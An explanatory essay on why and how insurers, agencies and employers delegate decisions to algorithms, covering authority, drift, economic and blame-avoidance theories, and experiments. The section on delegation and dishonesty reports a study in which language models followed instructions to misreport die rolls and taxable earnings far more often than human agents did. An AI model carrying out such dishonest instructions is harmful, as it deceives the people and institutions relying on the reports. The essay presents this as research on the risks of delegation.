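# How Organizations Decide to Delegate Decisions to Algorithms

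## What it means to give a decision to an algorithm

Insurers, welfare agencies, employers and tax offices make large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, whom to interview or which tax return to audit. Many of them now give part of that work to an algorithmic system, which is software that recommends or makes decisions about cases. The software may apply fixed rules written by people, or use machine learning to derive its rules from past cases. An organization delegates a decision when it transfers some or all of it to such a system. Arguments about a particular system are often about how much of the decision is delegated.

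A health insurer's claims office might have to decide what day to stop paying for each patient who is recovering in a nursing home after an operation or a stroke. A nurse in the office uses software that predicts each patient's length of stay by comparing them with past patients. The office could use this prediction in four different ways.

| Level of delegation | What the software does in the claims office | What happens if the nurse does nothing |
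|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Gathers the records and shows how long similar patients stayed | Payment continues until somebody decides |
| Recommends | Proposes that payment stop on day 17, for the nurse to accept or reject | Payment continues until somebody decides |
| Decides unless a person intervenes | Schedules the letter that stops payment and gives the nurse a day to block it | The letter goes out |
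| Decides alone | Sends the letter; staff see the case only if the patient appeals | The letter goes out, and the nurse had no chance to block it |

The last column is the quickest way to classify a system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal role of people in automated processes, compares the person to a gate when the system only recommends, because nothing passes unless the person opens it. It compares a person who can only intervene to a switch, because the process reaches a decision by default and the person can divert it. A nurse who watches the queue of letters and finds nothing to change has had no causal effect on those letters, but she is still useful because she would have stopped a bad one.

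Engineers have used finer scales. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, and a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, lists them all. The top four differ only in what the computer reports to the human after acting, so a claims office can treat all four as the computer deciding alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that automation can apply separately to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An office might fully automate record-gathering and still have a person write every letter. Writers on governance tend to speak of a human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This arrangement can handle large volumes of decisions, but the person notices harm to an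 individual late.

### Who decides when a human has the last word

In the recommending office, the nurse has formal authority, the recognized right to make or overturn the decision. Effective authority is actual influence over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997), an economics paper about superiors and subordinates that calls the second kind "real" authority. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who oversees too many matters to learn about each will approve what is proposed, since an uninformed change could easily make things worse. The paper derives in a formal model that the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

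Software can take the role of a subordinate, recommending decisions that a human approves or overrides. A nurse who reviews an insurer's software recommendations at two minutes per case handles about 200 cases in a working day. If her decisions must also match the software's in 97% of cases, she can override it, or depart from its output, only six times a day. If the software is wrong for 5% of patients, ten of the 200 recommendations need correcting. Even if she spotted all ten in the time allowed, she would have to let four stand or miss her target. Her job description has not changed, and the insurer can still truthfully tell a regulator that a nurse makes the final decision in every case.

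The numbers in that example are made up, but a real company has used a very similar arrangement. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages nursing-home care for private Medicare plans in the United States. Its algorithm predicts how long a patient will stay. Case managers run it, assemble the records and either press for more care or recommend a denial, and a physician makes the final call. In 2022 the company set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to under 1%. The company calculated the figure across a caseload, so if ten patients had 100 predicted days between them, they could stay 101 days in total. To meet the target, a case manager could therefore get one patient an extra week only if other patients left early.

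UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It told the reporters that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. The documents show that the target existed, but there is less evidence of its effect on decisions. That evidence comes from a handful of former employees, one of whom said she lost her job partly for missing the target, and from internal messages in which staff complained that physicians had overruled their requests for more care.

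Time pressure can have the same effect even without an agreement target. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system at the insurer Cigna that compares each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepts for a given diagnosis. It flags the mismatches, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours of doctors' time instead of about 100. Formally, the system recommends and a doctor decides, but it is hard to see what the doctor adds in 1.2 seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

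Fixed rules can take over a decision as thoroughly as machine learning can, even though people write them. For simple rules, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, attributes the decision to the people who set the rule. According to its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business that fixes in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the system only applies it. One could say the same of Cigna's software, because people wrote its list, but the argument is weaker for medical claims. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the people who write a list have never seen the patient's file.

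Information matters as much as time. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) asks whether a bank employee who sees an algorithm's assessment of a loan applicant, and knows nothing else about the applicant, really makes the decision. He and a colleague, Douer, have proposed measuring how much the whole process reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and what share of that reduction is due to the person. The person's share shrinks quickly once the software classifies cases better than the person does. Since organizations seldom install software that performs worse than their staff, Meyer expects the share to be small in most working systems. He also says that reviewers can be blamed both for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a right one.

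Laws that require human involvement have often overlooked all this. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so, read literally, the restriction does not apply if a human is even nominally involved. The United Kingdom has since tightened the wording. Under rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), a decision counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. For the ICO, that means a trained person considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect and has the discretion and authority to change it. Designing the system does not count, and neither do spot checks, because they leave some cases unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative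 and Agentic AI* adds that people should be able to override the system without harming their careers, a condition that the NaviHealth targets would make hard to meet.

A reviewer with ample time and the freedom to overrule an algorithm still makes the decision, but that does not guarantee a better one. Judges in several American jurisdictions kept effective authority over pretrial release and often used it to detain defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Green counts this among the evidence that people tend to override algorithms badly. But he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

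### Buying, deploying and removing review

Adopting an algorithm involves at least three decisions, though people often speak of it as a single moment. Somebody agrees to buy the system through the organization's procurement process, somebody puts it into use on real cases, and somebody lets its output stand without review.

In the claims office, a purchasing department might sign the contract after comparing prices and features, and the head of claims might switch the software on for patients with new knees. A committee might formally decide to let the output stand, or this might happen because a supervisor raised the daily quota or because the nurse stopped opening the files late in the afternoon. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who oversees the development and deployment of a system, from a practical one,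 who settles individual cases with its help. The strategic decision-maker may never see a case, and the practical one may have had no say in whether to use the system.

In one recruitment example, nobody seems to have chosen to remove human review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its March 2026 findings on automated hiring, describes an employer whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The employer trains its managers to review every score, but in practice a manager reads the green candidates carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a manager clicked the button. The employer therefore delegates more of the decision for low-scoring candidates than for high-scoring ones, while its instructions describe only the review that high-scoring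 candidates receive. The ICO had earlier noted that many suppliers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but that employers were using them that way anyway.

### Mandates and drift

Suppose the claims office needs a committee's consent before it uses the software on any case. The committee is the approver. It agrees that the software may recommend an end date for patients recovering from knee operations, that only trained nurses will use it, and that a nurse will read the file before every denial. The mandate is this set of agreed terms, which covers the software's uses, who may use it, and its degree of autonomy.

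A sensible committee would also ask for validation, a test of whether the system performs well enough for its intended use. The NaviHealth algorithm predicts a patient's stay from the care that similar patients received in the past. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out to Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because their money has run out or their insurance is poor. A model could therefore predict stays very accurately and still be a bad guide to when a patient is well enough to go home. Validating the algorithm for planning discharges would not show that it is fit for deciding when to stop payment. NaviHealth has published no study of the algorithm's real-world performance for either purpose.

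Drift occurs when a system's use or autonomy goes beyond its mandate without a new decision by an approver. If the office starts running stroke patients through the software because the knee patients went smoothly, and nobody asks the committee, the system's use has drifted. If the nurses stop reading files, its autonomy has drifted, even though the software and the patients are the same. Expansion is not drift if an approver decides on it. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to their list. A presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 new denials and save about $2.4 million a year, and it acknowledged "a negative customer experience". Cigna weighed the change and added the test, so it extended the mandate by a deliberate decision.

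The tightening at NaviHealth is harder to classify. Managers set the new targets deliberately, so if they had the right to approve a larger role for the algorithm, they exercised it. But NaviHealth also worked for other insurers, such as Humana. If a client had agreed to a planning guide and did not know about the targets, it could fairly say that NaviHealth had exceeded its mandate. The contracts and minutes needed to settle the question are not public.

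### Why approval is hard to observe

Anyone studying a delegated decision can ask who approved the delegation, on what evidence, and how the system's role changed afterwards. Researchers have been slow to answer these questions. Most published work concerns whether decision support can perform a task, and Meyer found few studies of organizations putting it into use. One review he cites identified 1,836 papers on computerized decision support in hospitals between 2010 and 2021, nine of which dealt with the cost of implementing it.

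Secrecy is part of the reason. Contracts, test results and committee papers are usually confidential, and what the public knows about NaviHealth and Cigna comes largely from leaked documents and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously. A lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report on a client only after filing a legal complaint.

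Asking organizations directly raises a different problem, because they tend to describe their practice favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also notes that many organizations label their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because a person usually remains involved. Its own work on recruitment gives reason to doubt this. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence they supplied that the tools were making decisions in practice.

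It is uncertain how far that finding extends beyond recruitment. It rests on just over 30 employers, according to Carter (2026) in *Recruitment Rewired*, a law firm's summary of the work. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, with no audit or investigation. Employers with something to hide could decline to take part, so the problem may well be more common than the sample suggests.

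## Theories of why organizations delegate

Outsiders seldom see how an organization approves a system, so much of what scholars say about why organizations delegate is theory. Economists have worked out what a person in charge gains and loses by letting someone else decide. Political scientists and sociologists have proposed motives that have less to do with good decisions, such as escaping blame or keeping up with similar organizations.

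### Information gained and control lost

In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and effective authority, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth. Each can try to find out, and more effort makes success more likely. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well that project suits her.

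Suppose the superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she keeps formal authority, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed and otherwise accepts his proposal, if he has one. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion. She can then expect:

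eαB + (1 − e)EB

If neither person's effort changes, keeping authority is worth eE(1 − α)B more to her than delegating it. The expression includes both e and E because the formal right matters only when both people are informed. When only one of them is informed, that person's choice prevails regardless of who holds the right.

However, delegation can benefit the superior because it changes effort. If α is 0.8 and each person has an even chance of being informed, the superior can expect 0.70B if she keeps authority and 0.65B if she delegates. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If his chance of being informed rises to 70% and hers stays the same, her expected benefit from delegating is 0.71B.

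The model implies that superiors will delegate decisions that matter little to them, that they trust the subordinate to make, or that are too new for them to know much about. Aghion and Tirole note that head offices often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep control of advertising, which affects the whole firm. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can stop him afterwards at some cost. A claims office whose software sends letters unless a nurse blocks them works similarly. If blocking a letter takes $50 of staff time, it makes sense to let stand any mistake that would cost the office less than that.

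A more surprising result is that a superior should take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. They can see that she is too busy to interfere, so they have a reason to work harder, expecting her to accept what they propose. This might justify overloading a manager of people, but it is a poor reason for giving a nurse 200 software recommendations a day, because leaving the software alone will not improve its recommendations.

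The main objection to applying the model to algorithms is that software has no career to advance, and the model omits the company that sells it, which does have interests of its own. Effective authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may stop proposing what they expect superiors to reject.

### When the delegate is software

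*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model by replacing the superior's investigation with an AI system. The system identifies the best decision for the organization with probability E, at no cost per decision. A human worker can also investigate, but this takes effort, and the worker's preferences differ somewhat from the organization's. The organization must choose whether the worker or the system makes the final decision.

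An algorithm has no interests of its own, which gives an organization a reason to prefer it, but a worker may "fall asleep at the wheel" if the algorithm usually makes the decision. A worker with the final say has more reason to investigate, because he can always act on what he finds.

Suppose the best decision is worth $100 to the organization and the worker's favourite is worth $90. The software identifies the best decision half the time, and its choice gives the worker a fifth of the benefit he would get from his favourite. With the effort cost that the paper uses in its examples (e²/2, where the worker's favourite decision is worth 1 to him), the results are as follows.

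| Arrangement | Worker's chance of being informed | Expected value to the organization |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 100% | $90.00 |
| Software advises, worker has the final say | 90% | $86.00 |
| Software has the final say, worker fills the gaps | 50% | $72.50 |

Even though the software is free, it makes the organization worse off under both arrangements. If the organization uses it anyway, the worker should make the final decision. With these numbers, the software would have to identify the best decision about 89% of the time before the organization benefited from using it, and at that accuracy the software should make the final decision.

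An organization may even prefer less reliable software. In the same example, if the software has the final say, raising its success rate from 10% to 40% lowers the expected value from about $83 to $72. The worker's chance of being informed drops from 90% to 60%, so the chance that neither he nor the software finds a good decision rises from 9% to 24%. Athey and colleagues use the term "unreliable AI" for a system that an organization deliberately leaves less reliable than the technology allows. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations workers dislike so much that they investigate to avoid following them.

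A procurement officer seems unlikely to ask for either, and the paper, which is theoretical and uses no data, gives no example of one who did. Its basic model also assumes unusually convenient software, which either finds the right answer or gives none. Real systems give wrong answers that look just like right ones, and much of a human reviewer's job is to catch them. The paper does cover software that sometimes recommends a worse project, but only to analyze the effect on the worker's effort. Still, the warning about effort is useful to an approver, because testing the software alone does not show how well the staff will work once they have it.

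### Who pays for the errors

Neither model includes the patient whose payments stop. A decision can make sense given an organization's own costs and still leave the organization and everyone else worse off in total. Suppose an office can have a person review each case for $15, with an error rate of 8%, or have software do it for $1, with an error rate of 11%. Each error costs the office $100 and other people $500.

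| Average per case | Human review | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $15 | $1 |
| Error losses that the office bears | $8 | $11 |
| **Total for the office** | **$23** | **$12** |
| Error losses that others bear | $40 | $55 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$63** | **$67** |

The office delegates because the algorithm costs it $12 per case, while human review costs it $23. But when everyone's losses are included, the algorithm costs $67 per case and human review costs $63, so the office should not delegate. Over 100,000 cases, delegating saves the office $1.1 million and costs other people an extra $1.5 million. This can happen without anyone in the office being careless or dishonest. The human reviewers are more accurate, but the office gets too little of the benefit to pay for them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show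 more generally that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

Appeals and liability can change the choice by moving losses back to the office. Human review costs $14 more per case and prevents three errors in every hundred cases, so the office will pay for it only if each error costs the office more than about $467. Suppose the office now loses an average of $100 per error, because one in five wronged people appeals successfully and each success moves $500 of the loss to the office. More than 93% of wronged people would have to appeal successfully before the office kept its human reviewers. If the rate stayed at one in five, each successful appeal would have to cost the office more than $2,333, nearly four times the original loss.

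Appeals are also one-sided, because a person who wrongly receives money has no reason to complain. If people find a software decision harder to understand or contest than a human one, they will appeal less often, which makes the software look cheaper to the office than it is.

Aghion and Tirole discuss a legal argument for holding superiors liable when they could have intervened and their subordinates cannot pay for the damage. The argument could extend to algorithms, since software cannot pay at all. But they report that courts and lawyers have increasingly wanted liability to also reflect effective authority, so that a director who oversees a few activities bears more liability than a director who oversees many. Applied to algorithms, that rule could reward an organization with less liability for giving each reviewer too many cases to read.

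The weakness of the cost comparison as a description of what organizations do is that it assumes they know the numbers, and an office that has never measured its reviewers' error rate cannot make the comparison. The official who approves the system also may not keep any of the $11 saved per case, especially in a public agency, but may well get the blame if the system fails publicly.

### Avoiding blame

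Voters tend to punish losses more than they reward gains of the same size, which gives officials a reason to protect themselves first. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sets out three ways of doing so, as distinguished by the political scientist Christopher Hood. Agency strategies limit an official's formal responsibility, for instance by delegating the work to another body. Policy strategies use procedures that remove discretion, so that nobody seems to have chosen the outcome. Presentational strategies use excuses, justifications and spin.

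An algorithmic system can serve all three purposes. A minister can point to the contractor who built it, the fixed rule that left staff no choice, or the supposed objectivity of the calculation. Agency and policy strategies have to be in place before something goes wrong, so a cautious official would settle responsibility for failures when approving the software, and might care more about this than about its error rate.

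The same motive affects what evidence an approver wants. Hood and Rothstein, in *Business Risk Management in Government*, warn that a paper trail of risk assessments can become a "procedural defence" for doing nothing of substance. An impact assessment written as such a defence might be long and thorough without having changed anything about the system. Hood and Rothstein also expect organizations that try to limit their liability to push risk onto the politically weakest public body, even if another is better placed to manage it.

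The main objection is that delegation may not protect anyone. Hood and colleagues studied about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British examination failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, and modelled how officials' responses affected blame the next day. Their results cast doubt on the idea that ministers avoid criticism for operational failures by delegating administration. In England, the dispute was over grade boundaries that the heads of the examination boards had changed, but both the education secretary and the chair of the qualifications authority resigned.

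Two cases are too few to show whether delegation deflects blame, and both concern delegation to public bodies. Software might offer even less protection because it has no chief executive who can resign, though experimenters have since tested this directly. Even if delegation doesn't deflect blame, an official might delegate in the mistaken belief that it will. Motive is harder to establish, because fixed rules also make decisions cheaper and more consistent, and an official who wanted only those benefits might sign the same contract.

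### Following similar organizations

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field become similar, partly because they copy one another when they are uncertain. A hospital that cannot tell whether a scheduling system works may buy the one that a respected hospital uses. Copying saves the hospital from having to evaluate the system itself and makes the choice easy to defend. DiMaggio and Powell also argued that organizations become similar through pressure from governments and other powerful organizations, and through shared professional training.

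On this view, an approver asks what an organization like theirs ought to do. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on AI and theories of organizational decision-making, calls this a "logic of appropriateness", a term from the organization theorist James March, and contrasts it with choosing by expected consequences, as in the comparison of $23 with $12. The article also discusses the "garbage can" model, in which solutions and problems meet more or less by chance when an occasion for a decision comes up. For example, a department with money left at the end of the year might buy a prediction system first and look for something to predict afterwards. The reasons in its files could then be sound even though they played no part in the purchase.

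Organizations can become alike without copying each other, which makes imitation hard to establish as an explanation. Two insurers with the same costs would make the same calculations and buy the same software. Copying can also be sensible, since a neighbour's two years of experience with a system may be better evidence than a vendor's demonstration. *Making Choices Rational* mentions another way organizations and their practices could become more alike, through machine learning on large pools of data, which it calls "algorithmic isomorphism". To show imitation, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as an agency that bought a system because its neighbours had, despite poor results in its own tests.

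### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe delegation as a process that took decades, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a choice somebody makes at a particular time. Officials at the Dutch student grants department once had great freedom in deciding who got how much. They estimated shopkeepers' incomes and gave some girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

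The department began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To print standard letters, it had to sort its decisions into standard categories. It then knew exactly what information each category required, so it could standardize the forms as well. Each step made the next one easier to automate. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept them. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and from then on a person considered an application only if the student objected.

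Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion passed to the lawyers and system designers who turned the law into software. These people had to define vague terms and decide how to connect databases. They could also get the law wrong. An administrative court later rejected the way they had coded the rules on students' travel expenses. Such an error affects every case to which the code applies, not just the cases of one caseworker.

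Automation goes furthest where a central agency handles many similar cases under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. Even there, Bovens and Zouridis think automation requires a "dominant coalition" of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. Such a group may already have made most of the important choices by the time it asks for approval.

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to these agencies. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. In both systems, the decision rules had become so tangled with older code that even IT experts could not isolate them. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because some systems could not delete a wrong decision, only attach a note to it. A person might therefore win an appeal and still have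 the old decision on file, where other agencies could use it.

At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposes improvements to the software. The developers have no formal authority, because managers decide which proposals to adopt, but they have much of the effective authority over how the system changes. If the managers are also the approvers, this is not drift, because they approve each change, but after fifty small changes the agency may have a system that nobody would have approved all at once.

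Critics have questioned whether discretion really moves. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff still interpreted and made choices, but that the software concealed this. Other staff kept some control through the information they entered. The account is also explicitly limited to large agencies that process routine legal cases. It may not explain why an employer lets software sort job applicants, where no statute defines who deserves an interview.

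### What each account predicts

The entries below are inferences from these scholars' arguments, since none of the scholars set out to predict how a committee approves software. Some entries overlap, and an organization could have several of these motives at once. The best way to tell the accounts apart may be to look at the evidence approvers ask for. A request for a local test of the software together with its users suggests a different concern from a request for a list of existing customers.

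| Account | Approvers | Evidence they want | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and control (Aghion and Tirole) | Delegate minor or unfamiliar decisions and keep those they know well | Detailed only if they have time and much to lose | Grows as they oversee more systems and check each one less |
| Human effort (Athey and colleagues) | May keep a person in charge of good software | Tests of staff and software working together | Staff investigate less as the software improves |
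| Cost to the organization | Delegate when their own organization saves money | Savings and the organization's own error costs, with little on losses to others | Continues until appeals or damages make errors expensive |
| Blame avoidance (Hood and colleagues) | Approve when a vendor, a rule or another body can take the blame | Documents that would defend them later | Approvers avoid asking about changes they would have to sign for |
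| Imitation (DiMaggio and Powell) | Follow respected organizations, especially when unsure | Names of other users, more than local tests | Use expands when similar organizations expand theirs |
| System designers (Bovens and Zouridis) | Managers accept what designers and lawyers propose | Speed, consistency and legal fit, with little scrutiny of the code | Builds up through many small technical changes |

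## Experiments and pilots on delegation

Researchers can test some motives for delegation in experiments. They give people a task, offer them an algorithm, change one condition at a time and count how many hand the task over. Organizations do something similar in pilots, which are limited trials on real cases, but few publish the results.

### Handing over an unpleasant decision

If people delegate to escape blame, they should be more willing to delegate dismissal decisions than promotion decisions. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this online with 288 students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers on a scale from 1 to 100. About half learned that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and the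 rest that it would dismiss engineers who scored below one. All participants could make the predictions themselves or delegate them to an algorithm that used the same information.

The researchers also varied what participants knew about the algorithm. Some went through ten practice rounds, in which they saw each engineer's real score beside the algorithm's prediction. The rest chose without practice.

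In Maasland and Weißmüller's experiment, only 66 of the 288 participants delegated to the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The practice rounds had a larger effect. Without them, 30% of participants delegated, compared with only 15% of those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame.

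"Aversion" may be too strong a word here, because people who kept the task lost very little accuracy. The algorithm's predictions were off by 20.0 points on average, and the participants' own by 20.7. The researchers deliberately matched the two so that participants would have no practical reason to refuse the algorithm, but this also gave them little reason to use it.

The experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance too. The engineers were fictional, and no participant had to face a dismissed colleague or a tribunal. The sample was also small for this purpose, so the odds of delegating a dismissal could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times the odds of delegating a promotion.

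The effect of the practice rounds matters more for approval. A committee that asks for a local test will see errors that a brochure would not show. If committees react as these participants did, those that test the software will reject products that less careful committees buy, even when the software is as accurate as their staff. Testing the staff on the same cases would give the committee a fairer comparison.

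### Telling software what to achieve

An organization that delegates also has to decide how to instruct the software. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how the form of the instruction affects honesty. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

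The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered the result of each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports (honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes) for the program to learn from | About 50% |
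| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to spell out a lie to cheat, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", while those who set a dial could turn it towards profit without specifying one. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or being seen that way, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to avoid both. They had not expected honesty to fall when participants wrote rules, where the cheating was explicit.

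In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study. The researchers had predicted that the two vaguer methods, the examples and the dial, would lead more people to delegate. These methods changed what people asked for, but the share who delegated was about the same for all three methods.

The main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups. This check matters because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who picked one at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about the rate observed. Relabelling the ends of the dial also made little difference.

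In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a large language model. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more of it from the model than from the person. A repeat of the exercise used a task in which people declared earnings subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

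The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instruction, was the most effective safeguard in these tests. A general reminder about honesty had less effect.

These results suggest two risks for organizations. An approver who gives software only a goal, such as cutting payments by 10%, can avoid learning how the software will meet it. Delegating to software can also remove employees who might have refused or complained, as some at NaviHealth did.

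However, a 25-cent temptation differs greatly from the incentives in a benefits office. Nobody in either experiment had a budget to meet, a vendor to deal with or a superior to satisfy. A demand for savings might overcome an official's reluctance to delegate, while the prospect of an audit might keep the official honest. The participants also decided alone, whereas an approver may be a committee whose members can check one another.

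### The inspectors who kept their own lists

Restaurant inspectors in a large American city were supposed to visit every establishment twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. In 2016 the city tried using algorithms to choose which restaurants to inspect first. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the pilot without naming the city. A 2022 draft with the same title and the same researchers, listed in a different order (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), describes the pilot in detail.

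The city compared three ways of ranking restaurants. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own wards in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. A more complex algorithm was a machine-learning model that was among the winners of a public contest. It also used information from the review site Yelp, including the text of reviews, star ratings and price range.

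Every inspector in the pilot received the same kind of list for each two-week period, which mixed the inspector's own top choices with those of both algorithms in random order. The department asked inspectors to work down the list but allowed them to depart from it. It told them that the city's data team had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but it did not mention an algorithm.

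The lists contained 1,042 restaurants in total, far too many for the inspectors, who visited 361 over the eight weeks. Glaeser and colleagues concentrated on restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. The table leaves out restaurants that more than one method had chosen. Violations carry one, two or five points, depending on their severity.

| Who placed the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found at inspection |
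|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

Both algorithms chose restaurants with far more violations than those the inspectors chose. The algorithm with the extra data from Yelp seemed to do almost no better than the other, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The inspectors were only about half as likely to visit a restaurant chosen by an algorithm as one they had chosen themselves. Nearly all of them favoured their own choices, so a few stubborn individuals cannot explain the result.

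By a rough calculation from these figures, the overrides led inspectors to find fewer points per restaurant. They visited 228 of the restaurants in the table and found an average of about 8.0 points at each. If they had visited the same number in proportion to the sizes of the three groups, they would have found about 8.8. If they had gone to all the algorithms' choices first, they would have found about 11.3, or 40% more than they did. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as similar ones they visited, which nobody checked.

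#### Why the better predictions did not help

Inspectors most often gave distance as their reason for skipping restaurants with many likely violations. But when Glaeser and colleagues compared the routes, they found that a restaurant chosen by the algorithm and not yet visited was often closer than the inspector's next stop. Other priorities might also have justified the inspectors' choices, but they did not do noticeably better at reaching overdue restaurants, popular ones or those with the most serious violations.

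The two versions of the paper differ slightly on why the inspectors overrode the algorithms. The draft reports little evidence that they were serving other goals. According to the published version, they were partly doing so, but they did not improve results on those goals overall.

The draft suggests that the inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood and older or cheaper businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors had chosen were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex one's. The differences in seafood and price were small, so this explanation remains tentative. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation, since the department never mentioned algorithms and the inspectors reportedly welcomed the use of data. The pilot also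 made the inspectors write down their own choices first, which may have encouraged them to stick to those choices.

The algorithms' success may be overstated. Past violations may partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was, in which case an algorithm would send people back to restaurants whose last inspector was simply strict. The researchers also treat the order in which inspectors planned to visit restaurants as a prediction of violations, because the department had told them to put risky restaurants first. But inspectors might have ranked restaurants partly by convenience.

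Athey and colleagues warned that workers might stop investigating when software usually makes the decision. This department, by contrast, paid for better predictions but delegated too little for them to have much effect. The city experimented with targeted inspections for a few more years, then returned to a system that used only data on complaints and the number of inspections required.

#### Other inspection departments

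Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, but all of them left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

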